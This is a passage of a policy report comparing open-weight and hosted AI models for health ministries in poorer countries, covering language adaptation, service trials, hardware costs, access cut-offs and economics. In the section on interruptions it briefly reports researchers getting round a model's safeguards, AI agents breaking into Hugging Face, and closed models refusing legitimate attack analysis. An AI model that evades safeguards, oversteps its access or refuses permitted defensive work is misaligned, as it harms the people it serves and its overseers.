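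A team may also need to extend the model's vocabulary. A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed list. If a word isn't on the list, the model has to build it from shorter pieces. Akera and colleagues give the question "How do I apply for a passport in Uganda?" in Acholi, a language of northern Uganda: "Atwero penyo nining pi karatac me wot i lobo Uganda?" Suppose the list contains every word of the English sentence but only the shorter Acholi words and "Uganda". The two sentences might then split like this:

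- English, 10 tokens: How / do / I / apply / for / a / passport / in / Uganda / ?
- Acholi, 17 tokens: At / wero / pen / yo / nin / ing / pi / kar / at / ac / me / wot / i / lo / bo / Uganda / ?

The exact split is invented, but using more tokens does raise costs. Companies that sell hosted access usually charge by the token, so the Acholi question would cost 70% more to send. On the ministry's own server, an answer with 70% more tokens takes roughly 70% longer to generate. The model can also process only a limited number of tokens at once, so less of an Acholi patient record would fit.

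Adding whole Acholi words to the token list means Acholi text takes fewer tokens, but each new token needs its own weights. In a Llama 3 model with 8 billion parameters, 10,000 new tokens would add about 82 million weights, or 1% of the model, and someone has to train them on whatever Acholi text exists. *SEA-LION-v4.8* (2026), from Singapore's national AI programme, describes models built from Nvidia's Nemotron 3 with the token list unchanged. Khmer, Lao and Tamil text took about five times as many tokens as with an earlier SEA-LION list. Other things equal, a server that could draft 5,000 patient summaries a day in Khmer with the earlier list would manage about 1,000 with Nvidia's.

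The next stage is continued training, in which the model keeps predicting the next token, as in its original training, but on the new text. This can make it lose old skills, so Sunbird mixed in examples of instructions, and the SEA-LION team added reasoning problems and computer code. This stage took the larger Sunflower model about 8 hours on eight of Nvidia's H200 chips, or 64 chip-hours. The larger SEA-LION model, with 120 billion parameters, took 187 hours on 32 chips, or nearly 6,000 chip-hours. If an H200 costs $3 an hour to rent, that is about $190 for Sunflower and $18,000 for SEA-LION, not counting failed attempts, later stages and salaries.

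A model at this point can continue a Luganda text but may not answer a Luganda question. Sunbird therefore fine-tuned its models on instructions paired with good responses, using about three times as many translation tasks as conversational ones. It kept the original weights fixed and trained a small set of added ones, a method called low-rank adaptation (LoRA) that needs much less memory. The models still made things up and sometimes repeated a word endlessly, so Sunbird also trained them to prefer good answers to bad ones. In one example, the good answer gives the title of Buganda's king as Kabaka, and the bad one as Mwami.

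Finally, people who speak the languages have to test the model. Professional translators put Sunbird's 100 English sentences, about situations such as doctors' visits and bank transactions, into every language for which the team could find a translator, 31 in all. Volunteers then found faults that a comparison of translations would miss. For example, when someone wrote in Dopadhola, for which there was little training text, the model sometimes replied in Acholi, a related language.

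### What adaptation gained

Nigerian teams have adapted Meta's Llama models in a similar way, mostly without the continued-training stage. The government and a local company, Awarri Technologies, made N-ATLaS for Hausa, Igbo and Yoruba. HelpMum, a health organisation, made MamaBot-Llama for questions about pregnancy and Vax-Llama for questions about vaccines. Most of the adapted models clearly outperformed the ones they started from. The tests use different scales, so scores can only be compared within a row.

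| Adapted model | Starting model | Data for adaptation | Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sunflower 32B | Qwen 3 | 0.75 billion characters of text | Translation, 31 Ugandan languages (0 to 1) | 0.19 | 0.40 |
| SEA-LION-v4.8 30B | Nemotron 3 | 150 billion tokens | Seven Southeast Asian languages (0 to 100) | 46.1 | 51.6 |
| SEA-LION-v4.8 120B | Nemotron 3 | 33.5 billion tokens | Seven Southeast Asian languages (0 to 100) | 49.3 | 63.4 |
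| N-ATLaS 8B | Llama 3 | 392 million tokens | Seven kinds of task in Hausa (0 to 100) | 28.9 | 44.1 |
| MamaBot-Llama 8B | Llama 3.1 | 36,000 questions and answers | Doctors' ratings (1 to 5) | 4.07 | 4.27 |

A model can improve a lot and still not be good enough to use. The Hausa figures come from *How much did N-ATLaS-LLM move the needle?* (2025), a community article that tested the model and its predecessor on a standard benchmark for African languages. N-ATLaS raised the Yoruba reading comprehension score from 23% to 36%, on questions with four options, where guessing would get 25%. With worked examples in the prompt, the Yoruba score reached 39% and the English score 81%.

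The developers' own ratings are harder to interpret. Awarri Technologies' *N-ATLaS-LLM*, the description published with the model, reports 140 evaluations in Hausa, with an average of 5.00 out of 5 for usefulness and 1.11 for bias and fairness. Practically every evaluator must have given the top mark for usefulness to a model they also rated as badly biased, so they may have misunderstood one of the scales. The 542 evaluations in Yoruba gave a more believable average of 4.03 for usefulness, and only 2.71 for fluency.

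For a health ministry, the most important of HelpMum's results is that fine-tuning made one of its two models worse. In *Evaluating Fine-Tuned and Base Language Models in Maternal and Vaccination Healthcare* (Ajibade, Odunsi and colleagues, 2026), two Nigerian doctors rated answers to 200 questions without knowing which model had written them. They preferred the pregnancy model to the original Llama in 78% of cases, and its answers had half as many critical problems. The vaccine model's overall rating fell by 5.2%, its critical problems almost tripled, and safety concerns rose fivefold.

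Ajibade and colleagues blame the quality of the vaccine data. GPT-4o, a hosted OpenAI model, had written about 89% of it from web pages, whereas clinicians had prepared about a third of the pregnancy data. Their explanation is plausible, but the vaccine model also had only a quarter as many examples, so the study can't show whether quality or quantity was responsible. Both doctors who rated the answers were co-authors, though they rated them blind and one of the two results reflected badly on their own organisation. A ministry that fine-tuned a model on its own clinic notes might not notice a similar decline unless it paid doctors to compare the old answers with the new ones.

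### Public services, pilots and announcements

Kenya has the clearest case of a public service built on adapted open weights. PROMPTS, run by the non-profit Jacaranda Health, sends free text messages to pregnant women and new mothers and answers their questions in English and Swahili. The Rockefeller Foundation, which supports the service, says three million women in Kenya have used it. Women enrol at public health facilities, and the service works on basic phones.

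Jacaranda first added AI in 2019, to sort messages by urgency and send pre-written replies. Its Swahili language model, UlizaLlama, followed in 2024, according to IDRC, the Canadian development research agency that helped fund it. Context's *Lack of African language AI tools deepens digital divide* reports that the model is based on Llama 3. *Building Maternal Health LLMs for Low-Resource Settings* reports that UlizaMama, the model behind the helpdesk, handles more than 12,000 questions a day, and that an automated system continually checks the quality of its answers.

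*Impact evaluation of a digital health platform empowering Kenyan women* (Vatsa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial of PROMPTS in 40 Kenyan health facilities with 6,139 pregnant women. The researchers randomly chose which facilities would invite women to join, then asked women from both groups about their knowledge and care. Women from the chosen facilities did slightly better in five of six areas, including knowledge, preparation for birth and newborn care, with gains of 0.06 to 0.09 standard deviations. A gain of 0.08 would move a woman from the 50th percentile to about the 53rd.

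The trial found no significant effect on whether women sought care for danger signs, when fast advice might save a life. It relied on women's own reports and was too small to detect changes in deaths or illness. Some women in the comparison group may have joined PROMPTS on their own, which would make the measured effect smaller than the true effect. But even small gains can be worthwhile when a cheap service reaches millions.

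The surveys took place in 2021 and 2022, before the Llama-based model existed. The gains therefore came from scheduled messages, reminders, human helpdesk staff and a much simpler AI that sorted questions and sent standard replies. UlizaMama may have improved on those gains, but HelpMum's vaccine model is a reason not to assume that it did.

Nigeria launched a second public service, GovGuide, in May 2026. It answers questions about government services in English, Hausa, Igbo and Yoruba, by text or voice. Meta built it on Llama models with the communications ministry, Nigeria's national AI centre and a local company, Publica AI (TechCabal, *Nigeria launches Meta-backed AI chatbot for government information access*, 2026). People can use it on the web or through WhatsApp (NewsGhana, *Nigeria Launches Meta-Backed GovGuide AI Chatbot for Government Services*). The launch alone doesn't show that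 people use the service often or get better answers from it. TechCabal expects poor rural broadband and low smartphone use to limit its reach.

Several other projects are at an earlier stage. Jacaranda is piloting PROMPTS in Eswatini, Ghana and Nigeria. *MAM-AI* (2026) describes a system for nurses and midwives in Zanzibar that runs a compressed version of Google's Gemma 4 offline on an Android device. In July, the governments of Benin, Kenya, Namibia, Nigeria and Togo announced a joint effort with GSMA, the mobile operators' association, to build African models (Whitehead, *GSMA and Five African Governments Launch ATLAS Umoja AI*, 2026). Many such projects will probably go no further. AI4D's *Getting to scale* observes that far more African health innovations show promise as pilots than achieve lasting national adoption.

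Chile's national AI centre leads Latam-GPT, a model for Latin America. Like SEA-LION and N-ATLaS, it is meant for others to build on, so the benefits of all three depend on what people do with them. N-ATLaS had only 259 downloads in the month before late August 2026, though downloads are an unreliable measure of use. Its licence allows up to 1,000 active users a month without a separate agreement, so a ministry could not offer it to the public on the standard terms.

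### Hardware, electricity and staff

To calculate how many bytes of memory a model's weights need, multiply the number of parameters by the bits used to store each one, then divide by eight. Developers often publish weights at 16 bits, but users can round them to 4 bits with some loss of accuracy. At 4 bits, the weights of a model with 8 billion parameters take 4 gigabytes. Data-centre accelerators, the specialised chips that run large models, often have 80 gigabytes of memory each.

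| Model | Parameters | Size at 4 bits per weight | 80 GB accelerators needed for the weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| N-ATLaS | 8 billion | 4 GB | 1, or an ordinary graphics card |
| Sunflower 32B | 32 billion | 16 GB | 1 |
| SEA-LION-v4.8 120B | 120 billion | 60 GB | 1 |
| A trillion-parameter model | 1.05 trillion | 525 GB | 7 |
| Kimi K3 | 2.8 trillion | 1,400 GB | 18 |

These are minimums because the model also needs working memory for every text it is handling. Seven accelerators hold 560 gigabytes, which leaves only 35 gigabytes of working memory after loading the trillion-parameter model. Working memory grows with the number of users and the number of tokens in each text, so languages whose text splits into many tokens need more. Some models use only part of their weights for each token (12 billion out of 120 billion in the larger SEA-LION), which makes them faster but doesn't reduce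 the memory they need.

Sadki (2026) argues in *You cannot download a data centre* that most developing countries can hope to control their models but not their hardware. He is probably right about the largest models and certainly right about making chips. But a useful health service may need little hardware. Jacaranda's PROMPTS service gets 12,000 questions a day, or about one every seven seconds. If its model has around 8 billion parameters, a single accelerator could probably handle that average load, although Jacaranda would need more for busy hours and breakdowns.

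The larger models are much harder to power. A server with eight accelerators can draw about 10 kilowatts, and cooling adds to that. Keeping it running through a four-hour power cut would take a generator or about 40 kilowatt-hours of batteries. A ministry could avoid some of these problems by keeping the server in the capital, where the supply is usually better, and reaching clinics by text message. It could also put a small model on each nurse's phone, as in Zanzibar. This needs no connection but limits the model to a few gigabytes.

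Skilled people may well be scarcer than chips. Besides engineers, Sunbird needed translators for 31 languages and HelpMum needed doctors. PROMPTS needs helpdesk staff around the clock. At the time of the trial, automated replies handled about 86% of questions. If that is still true, staff have to handle nearly 1,700 of the 12,000 questions that arrive each day. A ministry that bought a server but didn't staff a helpdesk would leave the most urgent questions to the model.

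Donors have paid for much of this work. The Hewlett Foundation and IDRC funded Sunflower, and Google's charitable arm gave Jacaranda a $1.4 million grant and fellowship, according to Citizen Digital's *PROMPTS*. Because the weights were public, these teams did not have to negotiate for access to a model, but they still had to negotiate for funding.

The United Nations has begun to recognise this problem. *AI Systems as Digital Public Goods* (Stinckwich, Wong and colleagues, 2026) examines when an AI system should count as a digital public good, an official label for open technology that supports development. In its foreword, the head of the United Nations University writes that an open licence is not enough by itself and that no AI system has yet earned the label.

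### Whether the projects needed open weights

The Zanzibar system needs downloadable weights because it has to work offline. Sunflower needed them because continued training on a billion characters of Ugandan text changes a model much more deeply than the fine-tuning that some hosted providers allow, and because the team wanted to give the result away. GovGuide is weaker evidence for the value of open weights. A hosted model might have answered questions in Nigeria's three largest languages just as well, and a foreign company built the service anyway.

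In 2025, hosted models were already close to Sunflower in translation. Akera and colleagues scored each translation from 0 to 1 by how many short strings of letters it shared with a human translation. For translation into English, the larger Sunflower scored 0.435 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.408. From English, the smaller Sunflower scored 0.366 and Gemini scored 0.301. One of the Sunflower models came first in 24 of the 31 languages, but the paper is inconsistent about whether it was the larger or the smaller one. Hosted models have improved much since then, so Sunflower may have lost its lead, particularly in Luganda and Swahili, which have more text online.

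Sunflower was much weaker on general knowledge. On exam-style questions in Luganda, Kinyarwanda and Swahili, the larger version averaged 42%, compared with 65% for GPT-4o, though the GPT-4o figure came from another study. A nurse seeking medical advice needs an answer that is correct as well as fluent. A ministry could use Sunflower to translate the nurse's question into English and a stronger model to answer it. A mistranslated symptom would lead to a wrong answer, so the combined system would need its own tests.

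Most of the projects already mix open and hosted models. Awarri used Google Translate and OpenAI's models to produce training data, and HelpMum used GPT-4o. For speech, which matters where many people can't read, projects have again used open weights. Sunbird transcribed its radio programmes with a version of Whisper, OpenAI's open-weight speech model. Jacaranda plans to adapt Whisper for a toll-free Swahili phone line, according to The Agency Fund's *Jacaranda Health*.

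A ministry should therefore try the hosted models for a language such as Swahili before paying anyone to adapt an open one. It has a stronger reason to adapt an open model for a language such as Acholi. When Akera and colleagues asked ChatGPT the Acholi question about passports, it read the word for "document" as "kilometres" and tried to work out a distance. They chose the example to support their argument, but a company with customers worldwide has little reason to fix that mistake soon.

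The recordings, translations and test questions a ministry collects will probably outlast whichever model it chooses. *OpenSeal* (2026) notes that SEA-LION's developers previously used Google's Gemma and Alibaba's Qwen as bases. They have now built on Nvidia's Nemotron. They could change supplier because they had their own data to train the next model on and their own tests to check whether it was better.

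## Is a downloaded model more dependable than access through a provider?

A ministry that keeps its own data and tests can replace a model it loses, but the switch may take months, so it needs to know how easily each form of access can fail. Nobody can take back weights the ministry has already downloaded, but it also relies on later versions, computers, chips and technical help, most of which other people control.

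| What the ministry relies on | Closed model through a provider | Open model on a rented server | Open model on its own server |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model | The provider or its government can end access overnight | The ministry keeps its copy | The ministry keeps its copy |
| Later versions | The provider can withhold them | The developer can stop publishing them | The developer can stop publishing them |
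| Computing power | Disappears with the model | The cloud company can close the account | Lasts until the server breaks |
| Chips | The provider has to find them | The cloud company has to find them | An exporting country can block replacements |
| Technical support | The provider can withdraw it | The cloud company usually looks after the server only | Depends on staff, who may leave |

A ministry can own its copy of a model's weights and rent the computer that runs them. This arrangement falls between renting a model and owning one, the two options that advocates of open weights tend to compare, as the World Economic Forum's *Open-weight AI* (2026) does. If the cloud company closes the ministry's account, another company can run the same weights with the same fine-tuning, and nurses using the model may not notice the change.

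### Documented interruptions

Microsoft suspended its services to Nayara Energy, an Indian oil refiner, in July 2025 because of sanctions imposed by the European Union, not by India or the United States. On 18 July, the EU had included Nayara, which is 49.13% owned by Russia's Rosneft, in new sanctions over the war in Ukraine. *Microsoft restores services to Russia-backed Nayara Energy* (Hydrocarbon Processing, 2025) reports that staff could not reach official email or company data, and that Nayara turned to Rediff, an Indian internet company, so they could communicate.

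Microsoft restored the services on 30 July, just before a Delhi court was due to hear Nayara's complaint. A news-agency report, Rediff's *Microsoft Restores Services To Nayara* (2025), dates the suspension to Monday 28 July, which would mean it lasted two days. It also says the court had taken up the complaint by that Monday, so the suspension may have begun earlier. Nayara said afterwards that its business had suffered no disruption, which is hard to reconcile with what it had told the court. The refinery did scale back, but because it lacked storage and ships. The suspended services were email and office software, not AI, but a company can switch off a hosted model in the same way.

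Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. Three days later, the US government, citing a security concern, barred foreign nationals everywhere from using it and the related Mythos 5. Anthropic could not check nationality in real time, so it cut off everyone, including Americans. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company complained that the government's letter gave no details of the concern.

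Anthropic later explained that Amazon researchers had got round the model's safeguards and used it to find software vulnerabilities. According to the company's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), weaker models could find the same vulnerabilities. Anthropic trained a new filter that blocks the technique more than 99% of the time but also refuses harmless coding requests more often. The government lifted its controls on 30 June, and access returned the next day, about 18 days after it was cut off. In *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, Bove (2026) called the outcome a "fragile truce".

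The interruption probably did little harm, because the model was three days old and Anthropic's other models stayed available. Al Carns, a British MP, complained that "British hospitals were piloting it", according to IAPP's *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic*, but patients can hardly have depended on such a recent pilot. A similar order against a model that a ministry had used for a year would do much more harm. Buying Claude through a second cloud company would not have helped, since Anthropic also had to restore access on Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's clouds. Being an ally did not help either. Britain and the European Union asked for exemptions, but TechRepublic's *Anthropic Fable 5 Withdrawal Exposes Sovereign AI Risks* reported no commitment from Washington. AI Frontiers' *What Export Controls on Anthropic’s Most Advanced Models Mean for Europe*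 notes that the order extended export controls from AI hardware to the models themselves, a precedent that may matter more than the 18-day interruption.

OpenAI's dispute with Cursor, a programming tool that offers a choice of several companies' models, was commercial. After Elon Musk's SpaceX bought Cursor, OpenAI gave notice on 28 August 2026 that it intended to stop supplying models on 12 November. OpenAI said in *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* (2026) that Musk's businesses had broken contracts before and that it could not be confident SpaceX would keep to its terms. The 76 days' notice was the longest the contract allowed, but OpenAI withheld future models immediately.

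When the deadline arrived, OpenAI extended it without setting a new date, according to Clubic's *OpenAI fait volte-face*. On 2 December the companies announced a new agreement that keeps the models available, with stronger protections over their use (The Standard, *OpenAI reverses plan to cut SpaceX-owned Grok Build access to its models*, 2026, which uses Cursor's new name). So Cursor seems never to have lost access to the older models. A ministry could face the same threat if it bought its system from a local firm and someone else then bought that firm.

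Retirement of old versions is more routine. In August 2025, Anthropic gave developers about ten weeks' notice that it would retire Claude Sonnet 3.5, first released 14 months earlier. Even if the replacement is better on average, a ministry has to repeat its tests, because the new version might handle Chichewa or drug doses differently. A ministry with its own copy can put off the change until it is ready.

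A provider can also refuse a particular task while keeping its service running. OpenAI's experimental agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. When Hugging Face's staff tried to analyse the attack, leading closed models refused to help because their safeguards treated the work as hacking, according to the World Economic Forum article. The staff instead used GLM-5.2 on their own computers. A ministry defending hospital networks might also need a model it can run itself.

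None of these cases involved a public service in a poor country, and there are too few of them to show how often hosted access fails. The disputes ended well for the customers, but Nayara could sue in Delhi and Cursor had a very rich owner. A small health ministry would have less influence. But its own server will break down too, and breakdowns in ministries rarely make the news. Eighteen days is about 5% of a year, and a ministry whose only server waits three weeks for an imported part will lose more than that.

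### A permanent copy and a continuing supply

A developer can't revoke a model that a ministry has already downloaded, but no developer is obliged to publish the next version. On Epoch AI's index of general capability, the best model's score has been rising by about 14 points a year. If that continues, a model the ministry never replaces will fall about 28 points further behind the best model in two years. An open model that starts four to six months behind already trails by 5 to 7 points, so the total gap would be 33 to 35 points.

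The old model will still summarise a patient record as well as it did on the first day. Its medical knowledge will become outdated, though the ministry can give it the text of new treatment guidelines or fine-tune it on them. The growing gap between it and newer models will matter more for tasks it could never do, such as reading scans reliably.

Developers have stopped releasing open weights before. OpenAI released the full weights of GPT-2 in November 2019, but it kept GPT-3 and its successors closed and didn't publish another open-weight language model until August 2025. A ministry that had built on GPT-2 would have waited almost six years for the next release.

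Alibaba has only partly moved away from open release. Cheung and Wang report more than 100,000 adapted versions of its Qwen models on Hugging Face. Qwen 3 Max is closed, so the makers of Uganda's Sunflower can't retrain it as they did the smaller models. But they can still use the smaller models Alibaba publishes, which are probably the only ones they could afford to run.

Having several developers to choose from helps less if one government can stop them all. Cheung and Wang report that China's Ministry of Commerce has called in Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu to discuss limits on their most advanced models. A ministry in another country that counted Alibaba's Qwen and Zhipu's GLM as independent sources might lose the successors to both at the same time.

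Hosted access is a more dependable way to get new models while the customer's relationship with the provider lasts. If Alibaba stopped releasing weights, its paying customers would still get new models, but users of the old weights would not. However, OpenAI's notice to Cursor shows that a provider can withhold new versions from a customer before it takes away the old ones.

### When owning is cheaper

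Owning a server makes financial sense once the ministry uses it enough:

**break-even volume (millions of tokens a month) = monthly cost of owned hardware ÷ hosted price per million tokens**

Suppose the ministry buys a server with four 80-gigabyte accelerators, enough to hold DeepSeek's 167-gigabyte model and leave some working memory. The server costs $120,000 and lasts four years, which works out to $2,500 a month. The server and its cooling draw 5 kilowatts, which costs about $550 a month at 15 cents per kilowatt-hour. An engineer's time, repairs and an internet connection add $2,950 a month, for a monthly total of $6,000.

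For comparison, Kenya's PROMPTS service handles about 12,000 questions a day. If each takes 1,500 tokens, including the instructions, background text and answer, that is 540 million tokens in a 30-day month. The hosted prices below are assumed round figures that average the charges for input and output tokens. The lowest is meant to represent a hosted open model and the highest a leading closed one.

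| Hosted price per million tokens | Break-even volume per month | Monthly bill for 540 million tokens |
|---|---|---|
| $0.20 | 30 billion tokens | $108 |
| $2 | 3 billion tokens | $1,080 |
| $10 | 600 million tokens | $5,400 |

On these assumptions, hosted access is cheaper for a service the size of PROMPTS at all three prices, though only just at $10. At $0.20 per million tokens, owning could never be cheaper. A server processing 2,000 tokens a second around the clock would handle 5.2 billion a month, far short of the 30 billion needed to break even, and each extra server would add to the cost. Even at full capacity, the ministry would pay about $1.16 per million tokens, and it would pay more in practice because a real service is quiet at night.

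If a local language takes 70% more tokens than English throughout the exchange, the break-even point at $10 falls from about 13,300 questions a day to 7,800, so owning would be cheaper for a service that handles 12,000 a day. A smaller model would reduce the cost of the server and electricity, but the ministry would still need the engineer, who accounts for much of the $2,950.

The calculation also counts all dollars equally, though some are easier to raise than others. A donor might buy a server and then leave the ministry to find $3,500 a month to run it. That could be easier than covering a hosted bill of $5,400, but much harder than covering one of $108.

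### What governments say and do

There are reasons besides price to choose hosted access. Daily Sabah's *Who controls intelligence?* (2026), an opinion article arguing for open weights, concedes that closed models offer the best performance, managed infrastructure and technical support. It also warns that running a model on one's own premises is "not inherently secure", since someone has to manage updates, watch for faults and protect the system. Patient records could well be at greater risk on a neglected local server than with a foreign provider.

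Governments nonetheless talk mostly about control. Nezar Patria, Indonesia's deputy minister for communication and digital affairs, warned in November 2026 of dependence on a few companies and of a "kill switch", according to JawaPos' *Wamen Nezar*. He said a country that stores its data at home still lacks full control if someone else controls the model that processes the data. But he did not think Indonesia had to make all its own technology, and he wanted cooperation on equal terms.

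iAfrica's *Algeria Creates Five Committees to Implement AI Strategy* describes Algeria's preference for open models that the country can host, inspect and modify at home. One of the five committees implementing the strategy deals only with large language models. Whitehead (2026) reports in *Algeria Creates Three State Agencies to Build Data Centres, AI Software* that the government set up agencies in December whose tasks include running its own data centres and developing AI systems. The government's own reviews have found that the country lacks computing power, suitable data and investment. Morocco and Egypt rely more on foreign partners, including the French developer Mistral AI and Nvidia.

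Ukraine opened a small state data centre for AI in late summer. It plans a tender for investors to build a larger one and intends to launch a national language model with the mobile operator Kyivstar in January 2027, according to Interfax-Ukraine's *Ukraine seeks investment partners for AI data center*. Such spending is unusual. Of the more than 60 countries with a national AI strategy, only a handful have backed it with dedicated public investment in computing, according to the World Economic Forum's *What does it take to build a competitive sovereign AI ecosystem?* (2026). The report recommends that countries manage dependence rather than try to build everything.

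India is trying to reduce its dependence on American AI while continuing to buy it. The country is Anthropic's second-largest market, and annualized Claude sales there had doubled since October 2025, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic’s model shutdown just handed India’s sovereign AI movement its strongest argument*. The government has chosen 12 companies to build Indian models (Outlook Business' *US Blocks Foreign Access to Advanced AI Models*). Even with those models, India will still depend on American hardware because, as the Carnegie Endowment notes, its processing power comes from Nvidia. *India and the United States*, from the Singapore research institute ISAS, argues that no other partner can offer India as much computing power or scientific research as the United States. Users of a domestic model can also be cut off if its owner keeps the weights.

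At a Washington summit on technology supply chains, S. Krishnan, a senior official in India's technology ministry, asked the US government about sudden disruptions, according to Open Magazine's *US, India Working on Structured Framework for Safe Rollout of Advanced AI* (2026). He came away with "an understanding" that access, once provided, "will not be cut off" (Deccan Chronicle's *US Assures India AI Access Won't Be Cut Off*). An understanding is weaker than a contract, and Krishnan also said that countries need at least three or four trusted sources for a variety of technologies.

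These four countries are all middle-income, with more money and bargaining power than Malawi. But a poorer ministry could follow Krishnan's advice cheaply by using a hosted model every day and keeping an open one in reserve. Storing its 167 gigabytes costs very little, and renting four accelerators at $3 an hour each through an 18-day interruption would cost about $5,200. The ministry would have to test the reserve model regularly and find a server when many other customers might be looking for one.

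## Who gains economically when a model is released openly?

When a ministry in a poor country rents a server to run an open model, it pays a cloud company, and the model's developer gets nothing. The cloud company has already paid a chip maker for the hardware, and both companies are probably foreign. Publishing weights therefore removes only one of the payments the country makes abroad for AI.

### One dollar

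Suppose Malawi's health ministry pays a company $1 for a service that advises nurses, and the company spends 40 cents of that on a closed model. In *The Latent Role of Open Models in the AI Economy*, Nagle and Yue (2025) found that closed models cost an average of $1.86 per million tokens in the summer of 2025, while open models cost $0.23, about an eighth as much. At those prices, an open model would do the same work for 5 cents.

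The table shows where the dollar goes under invented but plausible assumptions. Running either model costs 5 cents, of which 2 pay for chips and 3 go to the cloud company. The company selling the service passes the whole saving on to the ministry. A foreign seller spends 15 of its 60 cents in Malawi, while a local firm spends all 60 there.

| Cents received by | Foreign seller, closed model | Foreign seller, open model | Local seller, open model |
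|---|---|---|---|
| Chip maker | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Cloud company | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Model developer | 35 | 0 | 0 |
| Seller of the service | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| Ministry, as a saving | 0 | 35 | 35 |
| **Total leaving Malawi** | **85** | **50** | **5** |

With an open model, 77% of the ministry's spending (50 of 65 cents) leaves the country if the seller is foreign, but only 8% if the seller is local. If a local firm used the closed model, 40 cents would go abroad, still less than when a foreign firm uses the free open model. In this example, where the revenue goes depends more on the seller's nationality than on the model's price. Nagle and Yue expect a substantial part of AI's economic value to come from applications, which is encouraging for countries with firms able to build them.

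A ministry that buys its own server may send a larger share of its spending abroad, because the hardware is imported. In the earlier example, the server accounted for $2,500 of the $6,000 monthly cost.

Revenue figures also leave out the ministry's 35-cent saving. The industry's sales fall from $1 to 65 cents, although the nurses get the same advice as before. Economists call the users' gain consumer surplus, the most they would have paid minus what they paid. Nagle and Yue cite a survey-based estimate by Collis and Brynjolfsson that puts the consumer surplus from chatbots such as ChatGPT at $97 billion. This is mainly evidence about closed products, but it shows how much a revenue figure can leave out.

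The ministry gets its 35 cents only if sellers compete. A sole bidder could switch to an open model, keep charging $1 and take the saving as profit. If that bidder is a foreign company, Malawi would gain nothing from the free model.

### Prices, use and savings

Nagle and Yue took their data from OpenRouter, a service that passes software developers' requests to hundreds of models and adds a 5.5% charge. It handled just under 1% of the market for API access to models. From May to September 2025, open models processed 20.67% of its tokens but brought in 4.18% of its revenue.

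Open models are cheap largely because any company with enough computers can host them. Sixteen companies offered DeepSeek-V3 through OpenRouter, while only OpenAI and Microsoft offered GPT-5. Having several hosts doesn't lower prices much if the developer sets the price. Five services sold Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, for example, all at the same price.

Nagle and Yue estimated how much more customers could have saved by using open models. For each closed model in each week, they looked for an open model that was cheaper and scored higher on a benchmark. Where they found one, they assumed all the closed model's use moved to it. Qwen 235B, for example, beat GPT-4.1 on two tests and cost $0.18 per million tokens instead of $2.00. These switches would have cut total spending by about 70%, or $24.8 billion of the $35.1 billion they estimate for the whole market in 2025.

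They also estimated how much open models were already saving people. If open models had disappeared and each user had moved to the cheapest closed model of at least equal quality, total spending across the market would have risen by 1.0% to 3.5%, or $350 million to $1.23 billion. The saving was small because few people used open models and some closed models were cheap too.

The smaller estimate is the safer guide to what customers had gained by 2025. The $24.8 billion estimate is based only on price and test scores, but customers can have other good reasons to stay with a closed model. Switching means rewriting and retesting software, and Nagle (2025) adds in *Revealing the Hidden Economics of Open Models in the AI Era* that closed providers may offer contractual assurances that no open model comes with. Some reasons are mistaken, though. Nagle and Yue met organisations that feared foreign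 agents could intercept their questions to a foreign model even when they ran it on their own machines.

Both estimates leave out fine-tuned models and models that people run themselves, so they miss the savings from projects such as Uganda's Sunflower and can't show how much a Ugandan gains from a model that understands Acholi.

Tunguz, in *The Thriving Ecosystem of Open Models*, reports that open models reached 69.1% of OpenRouter's tokens in a later snapshot. Asplund (2026), in *OpenRouter growing 29% MoM at $140M/year*, reports that Chinese open models alone went from a small fraction of use to more than half after March 2026, while OpenRouter's revenue per token fell by about 60%. OpenRouter charges a percentage of what customers spend, so customers were presumably paying much less per token.

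OpenRouter's figures don't show that open models now do two-thirds of the world's AI work. Its customers are mostly developers who can easily switch models, and Tunguz says open models are still a fraction of all use. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025) leaves out OpenRouter's data because the company's customers are a limited group and the figures are skewed towards models that people can't easily get elsewhere.

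None of this shows how much people in poor countries save. Microsoft's *Global AI Adoption in 2025* (2026) comes closer by estimating that DeepSeek use is two to four times higher in Africa than in other regions. It attributes this to the free chatbot, which doesn't require a credit card, and to promotion by Chinese companies such as Huawei. But DeepSeek hosts the chatbot and could have offered it without publishing any weights. Microsoft also competes with DeepSeek and estimated use from its own products' data, adjusted for other devices. Those adjustments are probably rough in countries where most people go online by phone.

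DeepSeek had not closed the overall gap in AI use between the Global North and the Global South by the end of 2025, whatever its effect in Africa. Microsoft estimates that 14.1% of working-age people in the South used AI, compared with 24.7% in the North. The gap grew from 9.8 to 10.6 percentage points in six months, though it might have grown faster without free models.

### Downloads, derivatives and scientific papers

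Researchers have better data on which countries make popular open models than on which countries use them. They measure popularity by counting downloads and derivatives, which are adapted versions that other people publish.

| Source | What it measures | Chinese models' share |
|---|---|---|
| Lambert and Brand (2026), in *The ATOM Report* | Downloads of about 1,500 leading language models, November 2023 to March 2026 | 56% |
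| Lambert and Brand | New derivatives of those models, February 2026 | 70% |
| Longpre and colleagues | Downloads of models of all kinds released in the year to August 2025 | 17% |
| Dunivin (2026), in *Who Uses Open-Weight Models?* | Open models in papers that used a single model family, January to June 2026 | 60.5% |

The first row is based on 1.15 billion downloads of Chinese models, 723 million of American ones and 163 million of European ones. Alibaba's Qwen accounted for 942 million of the Chinese total. Longpre and colleagues found a much smaller Chinese share, partly because they included image, speech and classification models and their data end earlier. They also credited repackaged models to whoever repackaged them. Three groups that convert models into more convenient formats received over 22% of downloads in the last year of the data, so some downloads of Qwen and DeepSeek were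 credited to repackagers instead of the original developers.

Every row groups models by their maker's country, so when a ministry in Lilongwe downloads Qwen, the download is added to China's total. Automated downloads inflate the counts, but an organisation can also download a model once and use it to serve a million people. Lambert and Brand count each request to the hosting site, whereas Longpre and colleagues count one per user per day. Neither method shows whether anyone used the model afterwards or who made money from it.

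Model sizes give some indication of who can use these models. According to Longpre and colleagues, the average model downloaded in 2025 had about 20 billion parameters, but the median had 406 million. A few users downloaded huge models, while most chose ones that could run on an ordinary laptop.

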